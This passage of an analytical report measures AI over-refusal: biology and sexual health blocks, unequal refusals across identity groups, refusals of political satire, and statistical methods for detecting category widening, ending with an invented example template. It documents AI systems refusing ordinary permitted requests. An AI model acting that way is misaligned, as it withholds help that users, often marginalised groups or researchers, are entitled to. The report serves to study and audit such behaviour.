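| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Harmful requests missed | 0 | 0 | 30 |
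| Harmless requests blocked | 950 | 100 | 130 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 95% | 67% | 87% |

Update A is better than Update B, which misses 60% of the harmful requests and still blocks more harmless ones. But a company could announce either update as an 85% cut in fallbacks.

The share of wrong blocks also depends on who judges them. Anthropic counts blocking a request about molecular design as correct, because the subject is dual-use. A chemist working on a harmless drug would call the same block a mistake. This report counts a block as wrong if it falls outside the harm that justified the filter, so the chemist has a point. Anthropic would reply that its classifier can't tell who sent the request, which is why the company offers verification.

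Anthropic may have a good reason to keep its miss rate private, since attackers could use it to estimate how much effort they need. That reason applies much less to the share of blocks that are wrong. Anthropic keeps most Fable traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so its staff could estimate this share by labelling a random sample of requests the classifier flagged.

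## Who bears the cost of AI refusals

When Anthropic blocked most biology questions, the rule was the same for everyone, but biologists lost far more than other users because they ask about biology more often. A system can also treat people unequally by refusing a request that mentions one group and answering the same request when it mentions another. A company can fix either problem without fixing the other, so each needs its own measure.

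### Two measures of unequal burden

A group's share of wrongful blocks shows how much of the total loss falls on its members:

share of wrongful blocks = wrongful blocks on the group's requests ÷ all wrongful blocks

If a group makes up 10% of users but receives 30% of the wrongful blocks, its members are wrongly blocked three times as often as the average user.

The matched ratio shows whether the system itself treats groups differently. A tester writes pairs of harmless requests that differ only in the group they name, and compares the false-positive rates:

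matched ratio = false-positive rate with group A named ÷ false-positive rate with group B named

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are gay. Each month, each gay user asks 10 harmless questions about sexual health and each of the other users asks 2. Everyone also asks 10 harmless questions about relationships, and gay users mention a same-sex partner in theirs. System A wrongly blocks 10% of the sexual health questions, whoever asks them. System B answers all the sexual health questions but wrongly blocks 2% of relationship questions that mention a same-sex partner and 1% of the rest.

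| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gay users' questions blocked | 100 | 20 |
| Other users' questions blocked | 180 | 90 |
| Gay users' share of wrongful blocks | 36% | 18% |
| Matched ratio | 1.0 | 2.0 |

System A looks fair by the matched ratio, but it blocks one question a month from each gay user, five times as many as System B does. Training System B on pairs of questions that differ only in the partner's sex could close its gap. That training would not help with System A, which would have to block fewer sexual health questions.

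The matched ratio is much easier to measure because it requires only a set of prompts. Measuring a group's share requires knowing who asked what, and few people would want an AI company to record their sexual orientation.

Guessing which groups use chatbots most for sensitive advice is risky. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people about 15 situations in which someone might want advice on mental health, sexual health or relationships. LGBT participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The estimate is rough because only 13 participants were not LGBT, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption that LGBT people ask chatbots more of these questions.

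### Prompts that name a group

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas, such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim person". The models had to predict the persona's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. On average, they refused 1.4% of the logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts.

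Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was highest for Black personas (14.7%) and White personas (12.3%). It was a little over 8% for Muslim and transgender personas and about 4% for male and able-bodied personas. The matched ratio therefore depends heavily on which personas are compared. It is 3.5 for Black versus able-bodied personas but only 1.2 for Black versus White personas, which suggests that mentioning any race triggered many of the refusals.

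Later Llama models improved greatly, while Google's Gemma models got worse.

| Model | Offensiveness prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% |

The researchers also ran the offensiveness task without personas. Llama 2 13B still refused about 75% of the prompts, so most of its refusals did not depend on the persona. Gemma 2 9B refused almost none, so nearly all its refusals in the runs with personas came from naming a group.

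Overall, the model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas. Their test also has limited relevance to users, because the model has to predict the persona's opinion rather than respond to the persona as a user. A model that won't say what "a Black person" finds offensive may be avoiding a stereotype, and it might still answer a Black user's questions normally. The researchers classified responses as refusals by their opening words, including "No,", which could also begin a real answer.

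Differences in refusal rates are harder to interpret when personas differ in several ways at once. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a survey on abortion as 627 personas. The model refused for 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other" and 8.1% of those listed as White. The "Other" group must have been small, since the model refused for only about 9% of personas overall. Some refusals mentioned that a minor was involved, so age may explain part of the gap.

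### How bias tests lose the refusals

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of nationality by asking three small models matched questions about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room. Another asked what should be done about matters such as housing assistance.

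| Llama 3.1 8B | North Korean | American | Matched ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Refusals, actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused nothing. The researchers point out that Llama may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

Many bias tests would miss this gap, because researchers often discard refusals before they score the answers for prejudice. If a scorer found prejudice in a third of Llama's answers to the feelings prompts for each nationality, the two groups would look equal. Scoring the refusals as unprejudiced would make the result worse, because Llama would seem to give better treatment to the group it refused twice as often. Llama answered only 17 of the 60 North Korean prompts, so the prejudice rate would fall to 9%, against 22% for Americans.

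Kashif and colleagues found something similar when they put the real refusals through seven scoring tools. On one word list, the answers about North Koreans had scored 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans, and including refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95. Another list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it contained the word "can" and the software split "can't" in two. Language models used as judges did no better. A polite refusal rarely looks biased by itself, and a judge that reads one reply at a time can't compare it with the answer about the other group.

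Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in the answers. Counting the refusals takes care. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", so a search for the straight apostrophe missed them all and lowered the ratio on the actions prompts from 1.76 to 1.15.

### Moderation tools and identity

Separate moderation tools have their own biases. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts, from tweets to film plots, through five of these tools, including OpenAI's classifier, Meta's Llama Guard and a moderation prompt for Anthropic's Claude. They divided the false-positive rate on texts about each of nine groups by the rate on all texts.

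Most groups scored above 1, though straight people and Christians generally did not. Every tool often wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions. Less predictably, some texts about men were also wrongly flagged often. On the collection that included film and television plots, the Claude prompt wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless texts about men, compared with 8% of all harmless texts.

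This is not a matched ratio, because texts about different groups describe different things. Films about men may contain more shooting, for example, and violence was the most common theme among the mistakes in that collection. One of the datasets came close to a matched test because it used the same short phrases with different identity terms. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.59 times its overall rate and phrases with straight terms at 1.83 times, a matched ratio of about 2. With the Claude prompt the ratio was only 1.1, but that tool flagged phrases about white people at more than five times its overall rate.

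OpenAI had trained its classifier on phrases like these, and the classifier wrongly flagged almost none of those about race, religion or disability. The training seems to have worked for every category except sexual orientation.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The tools tended to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about sexual orientation as sexual content, much as school filters labelled LGBT sites as pornography. These tests date from 2024, so the tools may behave differently now.

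### Thin evidence on LGBT and sexual health questions

Nobody seems to have published a matched test of ordinary LGBT and sexual health questions on the leading chatbots of late 2026. In one of the nearest studies, *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models refused LGBT questions 42% of the time, more than any other topic in a set of 29 sensitive survey questions, compared with 22% for gender equality. But those questions were about attitudes, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, and a model that declines to give a view on that may still explain where to get an HIV test.

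*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), by contrast, reports that when researchers asked models how society views various groups, refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group.

The evidence of overblocking in sexual health is mostly isolated failures, such as GPT-5's refusal to repeat the Wikipedia page on medical abortion. What people want to know is better documented. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) found that menstruation, sex and contraceptives made up a third of the topics people discussed with a Nepali-language chatbot. A classifier that misjudged those three subjects could ruin such a service, but the figures don't show whether this happened.

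Tests run through developer APIs may also understate the restrictions ordinary users face. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that web chat interfaces consistently apply stricter moderation.

### Criticism of governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about those five and 14% of requests about the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US), a matched ratio of 2.4.

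Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. When it refused one against Turkey's president, it wrote that it applied the same rule to "any political figure, regardless of country".

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. One possibility is that models absorb restrictions from their training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* that found government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The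 board asked all its questions in English, so this could explain its results only if the influence carries over from one language to another.

Another possibility is that safety training has made models more likely to refuse requests that could put people in danger. They refused flyers more often than limericks, and flyers are riskier to hand out. The flyer prompt also set the protest in the country being criticized, where insulting the king, for example, may be a crime. The board's worry that a demonstrator in Brisbane would get less help with a protest against China is plausible, but its flyer prompt did not describe that situation.

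Companies may also have chosen caution to avoid trouble with governments. If so, they did not apply it to every question, because the models declined to give opinions on leaders and governments 41% of the time for both sets of countries. Whatever their cause, the refusals of flyers and limericks are avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast made none.

Taiwan complicates any explanation based on speech laws. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Some of the board's other figures for single models need careful reading. The board writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or limericks, but its table lists a 25% refusal rate for those about Taiwan. The text and table would agree if the table's Gemini and DeepSeek labels were swapped,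 and the 25% would then belong to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

### Costs of different sizes

Both measures of burden weight every wrongful block equally, but some blocks do far more harm than others. Someone who is refused after asking about killing a Python process can rephrase the question in ten seconds.

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of requests on average. Explicit language and African American English, especially a racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal. Models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original study. Anyone who relied on the remaining output would have gotten a distorted picture of the young Black men interviewed.

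The worst case is a person in danger who gets no help. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) notes that safeguards restrict discussion of self-harm, trauma and abuse, subjects people seek support for. A refusal does more harm when someone has no alternative, as the title of the survey by Hobbs and colleagues suggests.

The wording of the refusal also matters. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test of mental health ethics, instructs its judge that a refusal is not in itself an ethical violation, and counts directing the user elsewhere as a refusal. That is reasonable for a reply that declines to act as a therapist but gives the number of a crisis line, whereas an error message gives the person no help.

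A sample of conversations can miss rare subjects. In the Nepali study, people discussed menstruation about 4,500 times as often as sexual violence. A tester who sampled a thousand conversations would probably find none about sexual violence, and so couldn't tell whether the system blocked that subject.

One solution is to give each level of harm a weight and add up the results. Take two systems that make different mistakes.

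| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Lost working sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Missed crisis resources | 0 | 3 |

If a rephrased question counts as 1 and a lost session as 20, System C scores 1,000 + 400 = 1,400. If a missed crisis resource counts as w, System D scores 200 + 200 + 3w. System D is therefore better only if missing a crisis resource is less than about 333 times as bad as rephrasing a question.

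These weights are value judgements, and no experiment will reveal the correct value of w. Leaving them out doesn't avoid the problem, because a plain count gives a missed crisis line the same weight as a rephrased question, and hardly anyone believes the two are equally bad. A tester can publish the number of mistakes at each level along with the break-even weight, so that readers can apply their own values. Sometimes the choice of weights won't change which system comes out ahead. If System D had missed no crisis resources, it would have been at least as good at every level and would have scored better under any positive weights.

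### The people a refusal protects

The discussion so far has counted only the people who lose from refusals, but others gain from them. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to filter too much, since AI systems have been linked to a suicide, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Dai and colleagues give examples of the harm done when social media companies moderated too little. Weak moderation on Facebook contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and unchecked harassment has silenced members of marginalised groups.

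The same people can lose from a filter's mistakes and gain from its successes. Suppose a harassment filter wrongly blocks 100 questions from gay users and stops 5 abusive messages aimed at them. The filter benefits them overall if an abusive message is more than 20 times as bad for them as a blocked question. With a filter for biological weapons, the losses fall mainly on biologists while the protection extends to everyone, so biologists' own gains and losses aren't enough to decide whether the filter is worth having.

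This is a strong argument for having filters, but a weaker one for accepting any particular pattern of mistakes. Blocking a harmless question about a same-sex relationship protects nobody from abuse. The mistake is defensible only if the company could not have stopped the abuse without it. A matched ratio well above 1 is a reason to doubt that, because a system that can safely answer a question about a husband and wife should usually be able to answer the same question about two husbands.

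## How to measure whether a category has widened

An over-refusal rate or a matched ratio describes a system at one moment. To find out whether a category has widened, a tester has to compare two versions of the system and work out what caused any difference. Used together, four measures can do this.

| Measure | Data it needs | Who can run it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen panel | Fixed test items and access to both versions | Anyone who can use the system | Established tests, but labelling each item under two definitions is a proposal for filters |
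| Rule-and-traffic split | Each topic's share of requests and block rate, before and after | The operator or an auditor | Established in demography, a proposal for block rates |
| Lineage audit | A record of where each rule or training example came from | The operator or an auditor | A proposal that relies on ordinary sampling |
| Repair measures | Dated records of challenges and decisions | Mostly the operator | Simple statistics, a proposal as a regular report |

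### Rerunning a frozen panel

A frozen panel is a set of test items that a tester labels once and reruns unchanged on each later version of a system. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a frozen panel for protein design, with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group request the same task on different proteins. In one group, they request a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin that the US government regulates as a possible weapon. The researchers froze the prompts before they tested any model, then sent each one to 19 models five times.

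Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, 23 prompts went from answered to refused, and none went the other way. Twenty-one of them were about harmless human proteins. The refusal rate on these kinds of prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while the model got no better at catching dangerous prompts.

To analyse such a result, let b be the number of items that only the new version blocks, c the number that only the old version blocked, and n the number of items in the panel. Then

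change in block rate = (b − c) ÷ n

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if changes in the two directions were equally likely. For 23 changes in one direction and none in the other, that probability is 2 × 0.5²³, or about one in four million. *evalci*, a free software library for such comparisons (Chandrahas, 2026), uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 items have changed and an approximation otherwise. The test should be two-sided because Ford and colleagues found that refusals rise between some versions and fall between others.

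Items that share wording or a subject tend to change together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that account for this. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Ten rewordings of a question about chemotherapy should count as one cluster, not as ten independent items.

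The tester also has to keep all other test conditions the same. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on part of their panel, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the non-Anthropic models and by at most 7 for the Anthropic models. How the tester accesses the model can matter as much. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a model refused all 15 times to rate the reliability of an ethnonationalist claim, but the same version gave a score every time through the developer API. A tester who used the app in May and the API in August could mistake that difference for a change in policy.

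One run per item isn't enough to tell a new block from an unstable answer. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* describes a model version that refused on some runs and answered on others even at temperature 0, which should make answers nearly repeatable. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't remove the need for repeated runs, and Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested.

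Repeats have limits too. If V is the variance between items, W the average variance between repeated answers to one item, and K the number of runs, the variance of the measured rate is

(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each item more times shrinks only the second term. Jordan found this in an experiment on how one refusal affects a model's next answer. With 60 items, going from one run to ten narrowed the margin of error for Opus 5 from 12.9 points to 8.6. With ten runs, going from 10 items to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. Three to five runs per item is a reasonable compromise, and an item counts as blocked if it is blocked in most of them. The tester should also run the old version twice to see how many items change without an update. If eight do, finding eight changes between the old and new versions is little evidence that the category has widened.

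A panel's main weakness is that its results apply only to the items it contains. The *RefusalBench* result provides strong evidence about protein design but none about questions on lab results. It also doesn't show which part of the system changed. Almost all the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason code, so the researchers attributed them to the access route as a whole and not to the model alone.

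### Labelling items under both definitions

Weidener and colleagues sorted their prompts by biological risk rather than by Anthropic's rules, so their figures can't show whether the widening was declared. Determining that requires labeling every item under both the old and new definitions.

US health statisticians did something similar when they adopted new rules for classifying causes of death in 1999. For Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, the raw material was a large sample of 1996 death certificates with a cause under each set of rules. They calculated

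comparability ratio = deaths assigned to a cause under the new rules ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old rules

Under the new rules, coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so they select it less often as the underlying cause of death. Without the double coding, people could have mistaken the resulting fall in recorded pneumonia deaths for a medical advance.

A single ratio of the category's new size to its old size works less well for a filter because additions and removals cancel out. If a new definition adds 50 items and drops 50 others, the ratio is 1. It is better to count separately the items covered by both definitions, only the old one, only the new one, and neither.

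| Old definition | New definition | What a new block means |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | Unintended widening |
| Outside | Inside | Declared widening |
| Inside | Inside | Less underblocking |
| Inside | Outside | A mistake, since the definition has just dropped the item |

Evaluators then apply the formula for the change in block rate to each row separately. The result for items outside both definitions measures unintended widening, and the result for items that the new definition added measures how fully the system enforces the declared change.

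*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides 542 biology prompts that would suit this method. Fifteen experts wrote the prompts and approved each by consensus after three rounds of review. Of these, 249 cover catastrophic risks, 149 cover dual-use research that only approved scientists should get help with, and 144 are harmless, some deliberately close to the boundary. Suppose a company has blocked only the catastrophic subjects and announces that it will also block dual-use research. New blocks on the dual-use prompts would be declared widening, while any on the harmless prompts would be unintended.

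Widening a category can be overblocking even when the widening is declared, as with Fable 5 and the question about breast cancer in men. Each item therefore needs a third label that records whether it falls within the harm that justified the filter.

The method also requires the old and new definitions in writing. Anthropic explained its August rewrite of the biology rules mainly through examples, so an outsider could label clear cases but would have to guess at many borderline ones.

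### How many items a panel needs

Two versions may receive different samples of questions, for instance when a tester draws fresh ones each month. The number of items needed for each version is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new block rates. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

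A frozen panel needs fewer items because each item is compared with itself. If no item goes from blocked to allowed, McNemar's exact test reaches the usual 5% level once six items have gone from allowed to blocked. If the panel is large enough that eight such changes are expected, there is about an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

| Rise in block rate | Items per version, different samples | Items in a frozen panel, no reversals |
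|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 800 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 200 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 160 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 80 |

Running both versions on the same items helps less when some items change in each direction. If the new version blocks 1.5% of items that the old one allowed, and allows 0.5% that the old one blocked, the net rise is one percentage point, and detecting it takes about 1,600 items.

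These numbers apply to each group of items the tester wants to judge separately. A panel of 800 harmless questions, 80 in each of ten subjects, can detect a one-point rise overall but only a rise of about ten points in any one subject. *BioTIER*'s 144 harmless prompts are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 11%, but not one from 1% to 2%.

A tester who sees no blocks in 300 harmless questions can't rule out a true overblocking rate near 1%. If a system wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, the chance that all 300 get through is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after n harmless questions without a block is 3 ÷ n.

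Testing many subjects makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent subjects and no real change in any, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to have changed at the 5% significance level. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. When Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to panels that cover three or more versions.

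### Splitting a rise into rule and traffic

A panel can't measure how much a change affected actual users. Operators can see the effect in their overall block rate, but that rate also rises when people ask more about a heavily blocked topic.

Demographers solved the same problem for death rates, which can rise because people's risks have grown or because the population has aged. Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out in full. Applied to blocking, it gives two sums over all topics:

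rule effect = sum of (new block rate − old block rate) × average share of traffic

traffic effect = sum of (new share − old share) × average block rate

The two effects add up exactly to the change in the overall rate. Suppose one topic's share of requests doubles just as the operator tightens the rule on that topic.

| | Share of requests | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | 2% → 4% | 5% → 50% |
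| Everything else | 98% → 96% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| All requests | 100% | 0.20% → 2.10% |

The overall rate rises by 1.90 percentage points. The rule effect is 0.45 × 0.03, or 1.35 points. The traffic effect is 0.02 × 0.275 for the topic, minus a tiny amount for everything else, which comes to about 0.55 points. About 71% of the rise therefore comes from the rule.

That 71% depends on how the formula divides the joint effect of the new rule and the new traffic. At the old level of traffic, the new rule alone would have added 0.90 points, and at the old block rates, the new traffic alone would have added 0.10. The other 0.90 comes from the two happening together, and the formula splits it equally between them. An operator could leave it out of the rule effect and attribute 47% of the rise to the rule, while a critic could include all of it and attribute 95%. Kitagawa also described a three-part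 version that reports the joint effect separately, and publishing all three parts would prevent this dispute.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only shares and rates, not individual records. An AI company could therefore publish the inputs without revealing anyone's conversations. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors, so an operator could also separate out other effects, such as a shift from the app to the API.

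Small topics and short periods make the result unstable. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, compared 2015 with 2025, and the results suggested that the changing mix of birthweights had added 0.45 deaths per 1,000. When the researchers pooled three early years and three recent ones, the changing mix appeared to have removed 0.91. A filter operator should likewise compare several weeks on each side of a change rather than single days.

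The rule effect is also broader than its name suggests. Demographers interpret it as the change that would have happened if the mix of groups had stayed the same, as *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* explains. For a filter, it includes any change in a topic's block rate. If students stop asking about biology over the summer and professional researchers don't, the block rate for biology will rise even if the rule stays the same. Dividing topics more finely reduces this problem. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real chats, compares releases of GPT-4 within bands of similar risk. Refusals in the riskiest tenth of prompts rose, then partly fell.

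The rule can also change traffic. *RAW* estimates that a refusal by the March 2023 release made users 17.4 percentage points less likely to re-engage. Suppose the tighter rule in the example had driven away half the people who asked about the topic, cutting its share from 2% to 1%. The traffic effect would then be −0.27 points, and the overall rate would rise by only 0.40 points. The number of blocks would look better because people had given up asking. The operator should therefore publish the topic's traffic next to the split and check any sudden fall against the panel.

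### Tracing items back to their seeds

If the panel shows unintended widening, the operator needs to find the cause. A lineage record makes this possible. For each rule, blocked site or training example, it lists:

- the seed or written rule that it came from
- its generation, counting the original flagged items as 0
- the program or model that found or wrote it
- the person or model that labelled it, and the date

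An auditor then draws a random sample from each generation and checks every item against the category's written definition, not against the item that led to it:

precision of a generation = sampled items that belong in the category ÷ sampled items

Two hundred items per generation are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 90% to 80%. The drift model predicts a steady decline from one generation to the next, and seeing one suggests that the operator should stop using the latest items as seeds.

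The record also lets staff correct the items that followed from a mistake. In the drift model, a wrong item in the first generation leads to 12 more by the third, about eight of them wrong. Staff who delete the first item can use the record to pull out all 12 and recheck them.

This would have been easy to set up for the jailbreak variants that Peng and colleagues generated. Saving the original attack and the intended harmful request with each variant would let an auditor spot failures like the one about an emergency warning device and check whether other variants of the same request failed in the same way.

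Tracing is harder for classifiers than for blocklists. A blocked site has an entry with a parent, but a trained classifier draws on all its examples at once, so no single example explains why it blocks a particular question. To test whether a seed and its descendants caused the wrongful blocks, the operator can retrain the classifier without them and rerun the panel. If the blocks disappear, that branch probably caused them. Retraining is expensive, so it makes sense only after an audit has narrowed the search to a few branches.

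### Measuring repair

Two figures show how well an operator corrects mistakes that people report:

reversal share = challenged blocks reversed ÷ challenged blocks decided

median time to reversal = the time within which half of the reversals happened

The reversal share is hard to interpret alone. The Camdenton school district granted about 80% of requests to unblock sites, while a vendor told NTIA that it had acted on a fifth of the requests it received. Camdenton may have had a worse filter, more generous staff, or students who challenged only the most obvious mistakes. A rising share within one system is more informative, especially if the number of challenges also rises.

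An auditor can test the quality of the review separately from the choice of cases by challenging blocks already known to be wrong, such as those on harmless panel items that the new version blocks. A good process should reverse nearly all of them. The operator should agree to the test in advance, and the auditor should keep it small, because fake challenges take staff time away from real ones.

The median time to reversal can make a slow process look fast because it leaves out cases that are still open. Suppose 100 people challenge blocks on the same day. The operator reverses 40 in two days and 15 more after 30 days, and the other 45 are still waiting after 60. The median time to reversal is two days, but the median wait is 30 days if the open cases are included. Medical researchers handle unfinished cases with survival analysis, and the same methods work here when challenges arrive on different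 days.

When the operator of an AI system reverses a refusal, the fix has to work for more than one wording of the question. A tester can write three rewordings of each question the operator says it has fixed, and report the share of questions for which the system answers all three.

Neither figure includes people who never complain, so these measures can't replace the panel.

### Where the measures can fail

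If a developer trains on the panel, deliberately or not, refusals may fall much more on the panel than on other questions, as they did with FalseReject. The remedy is to publish some items, so that critics can judge their quality, and hide the rest. If the block rate then falls much further on the public items than on the hidden ones, the public items have probably leaked into the training data.

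To show readers that a hidden panel hasn't been changed, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An operator that keeps logs can see the hidden items as soon as someone runs them, so the tester should also hold some items in reserve, use each part of the reserve for only one comparison, and then move that part to the public set.

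An old panel also lacks new topics, as the older over-refusal tests do. The tester should add new items in dated batches, run each batch on both the old and new versions of the system, and report each batch separately. There may be little time to do this before the old version becomes unavailable. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's experiments had no fixed version that a later tester could request, so anyone who repeats the work will be testing whatever the company offers by then.

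Labellers will disagree, above all about borderline items. Simple agreement can hide how much. Suppose two people label 100 items, each marks five as harmful, and they choose entirely different ones. They agree on 90% of the items without agreeing on a single harmful one. Krippendorff's alpha, an established measure, corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

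α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the example, it is about −0.05. According to Weidener and colleagues, researchers often want an α of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. In their own study, they sent individual items to a person for review when agreement among their three AI judges was below 0.5.

Discarding disputed items would raise α but also remove the items most likely to show widening. It is better to keep them, settle their labels by a fixed rule, and report the result with and without them. The labellers should not know which items the system blocked, since that might influence their judgement.

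The rule-and-traffic split, the lineage audit and most repair figures depend on records that operators hold and outsiders can't see. This is the hardest failure to fix. For public bodies, records requests help. Besides lists of blocked sites, The Markup asked school districts for the right documents for measuring repair: the sites that staff had manually blocked or unblocked, the policies for challenging a block, and the contract with the filter company. But districts can refuse, as many did, and private AI companies don't have to answer such requests.

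Audited access is the best remedy for private systems. An outside auditor works inside the company, runs calculations that both sides agreed on beforehand, and publishes totals without individual conversations. This lets the auditor confirm the shares, rates and sample sizes while the company keeps its classifier's weak points secret. However, a company can decline an audit or choose an auditor who depends on its business. Until a company agrees, outsiders can still use the frozen panel, which requires only ordinary access to the product.

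### A reporting template

The template below contains invented figures for a fictional AI company. The company's "poisoning" category covered instructions for poisoning a person, and the company announced that it would extend the category to poisoning an animal. The new classifier then started blocking questions such as "Which houseplants are toxic to cats?" The overall block rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points, which would have seemed too small to matter, but the block rate for harmless questions in the panel more than tripled.

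| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant 4 and Assistant 5, consumer app, default settings |
| Old definition | Instructions for poisoning a person |
| New definition | Instructions for poisoning a person or an animal, announced May 4 |
| Panel | 1,200 items, five runs each, blocked if at least three runs are blocked |
| Same-version check | Two tests of Assistant 4: three items newly blocked, four released |
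| Outside both definitions (1,000 items) | 12 blocked before, 41 after (33 new blocks, 4 released) |
| Unintended widening | +2.9 points (95% interval 1.7 to 4.1) |
| New definition only (100 items) | 9 blocked before, 86 after (78 new blocks, 1 released) |
| Declared widening | +77 points (68 to 86) |
| Inside both definitions (100 items) | 91 blocked before, 95 after, no clear change (−0.7 to +8.7 points) |
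| Traffic, four weeks before and after | Topic share 0.5% → 0.6%, topic block rate 8% → 20%, all other requests 0.1% |
| Overall block rate | 0.14% → 0.22%, up 0.080 points: 0.066 from the rule, 0.014 from traffic |
| Lineage, 200 items audited per generation | Precision 98% (generation 0), 92% (generation 1), 79% (generation 2) |
| Main source of error | One seed about a neighbour's dog, the origin of 31 of the 42 wrong items in generation 2 |
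| Repair | 640 challenges: 390 reversed, 210 upheld, 40 open; reversal share 65% |
| Speed of repair | Median 5 days to reversal, 6 days to any decision with open cases included |
| Rewording check | 41 of 50 repaired questions get through in all three new wordings |
| Labelling | α = 0.78; without 60 disputed items, unintended widening is +2.1 points |
| Leak check | +3.3 points on 800 hidden items, +1.5 on 200 public ones |
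| Dated additions | 150 items on garden pesticides, added May 18: 1 blocked by Assistant 4, 9 by Assistant 5 |
| Access | Outside auditor saw traffic totals and lineage records, but no conversations |
| Finding | The category widened beyond its new definition, mainly to questions about keeping pets safe |
| Action | Recheck all 412 descendants of the seed, retrain, and rerun the panel by June 30 |
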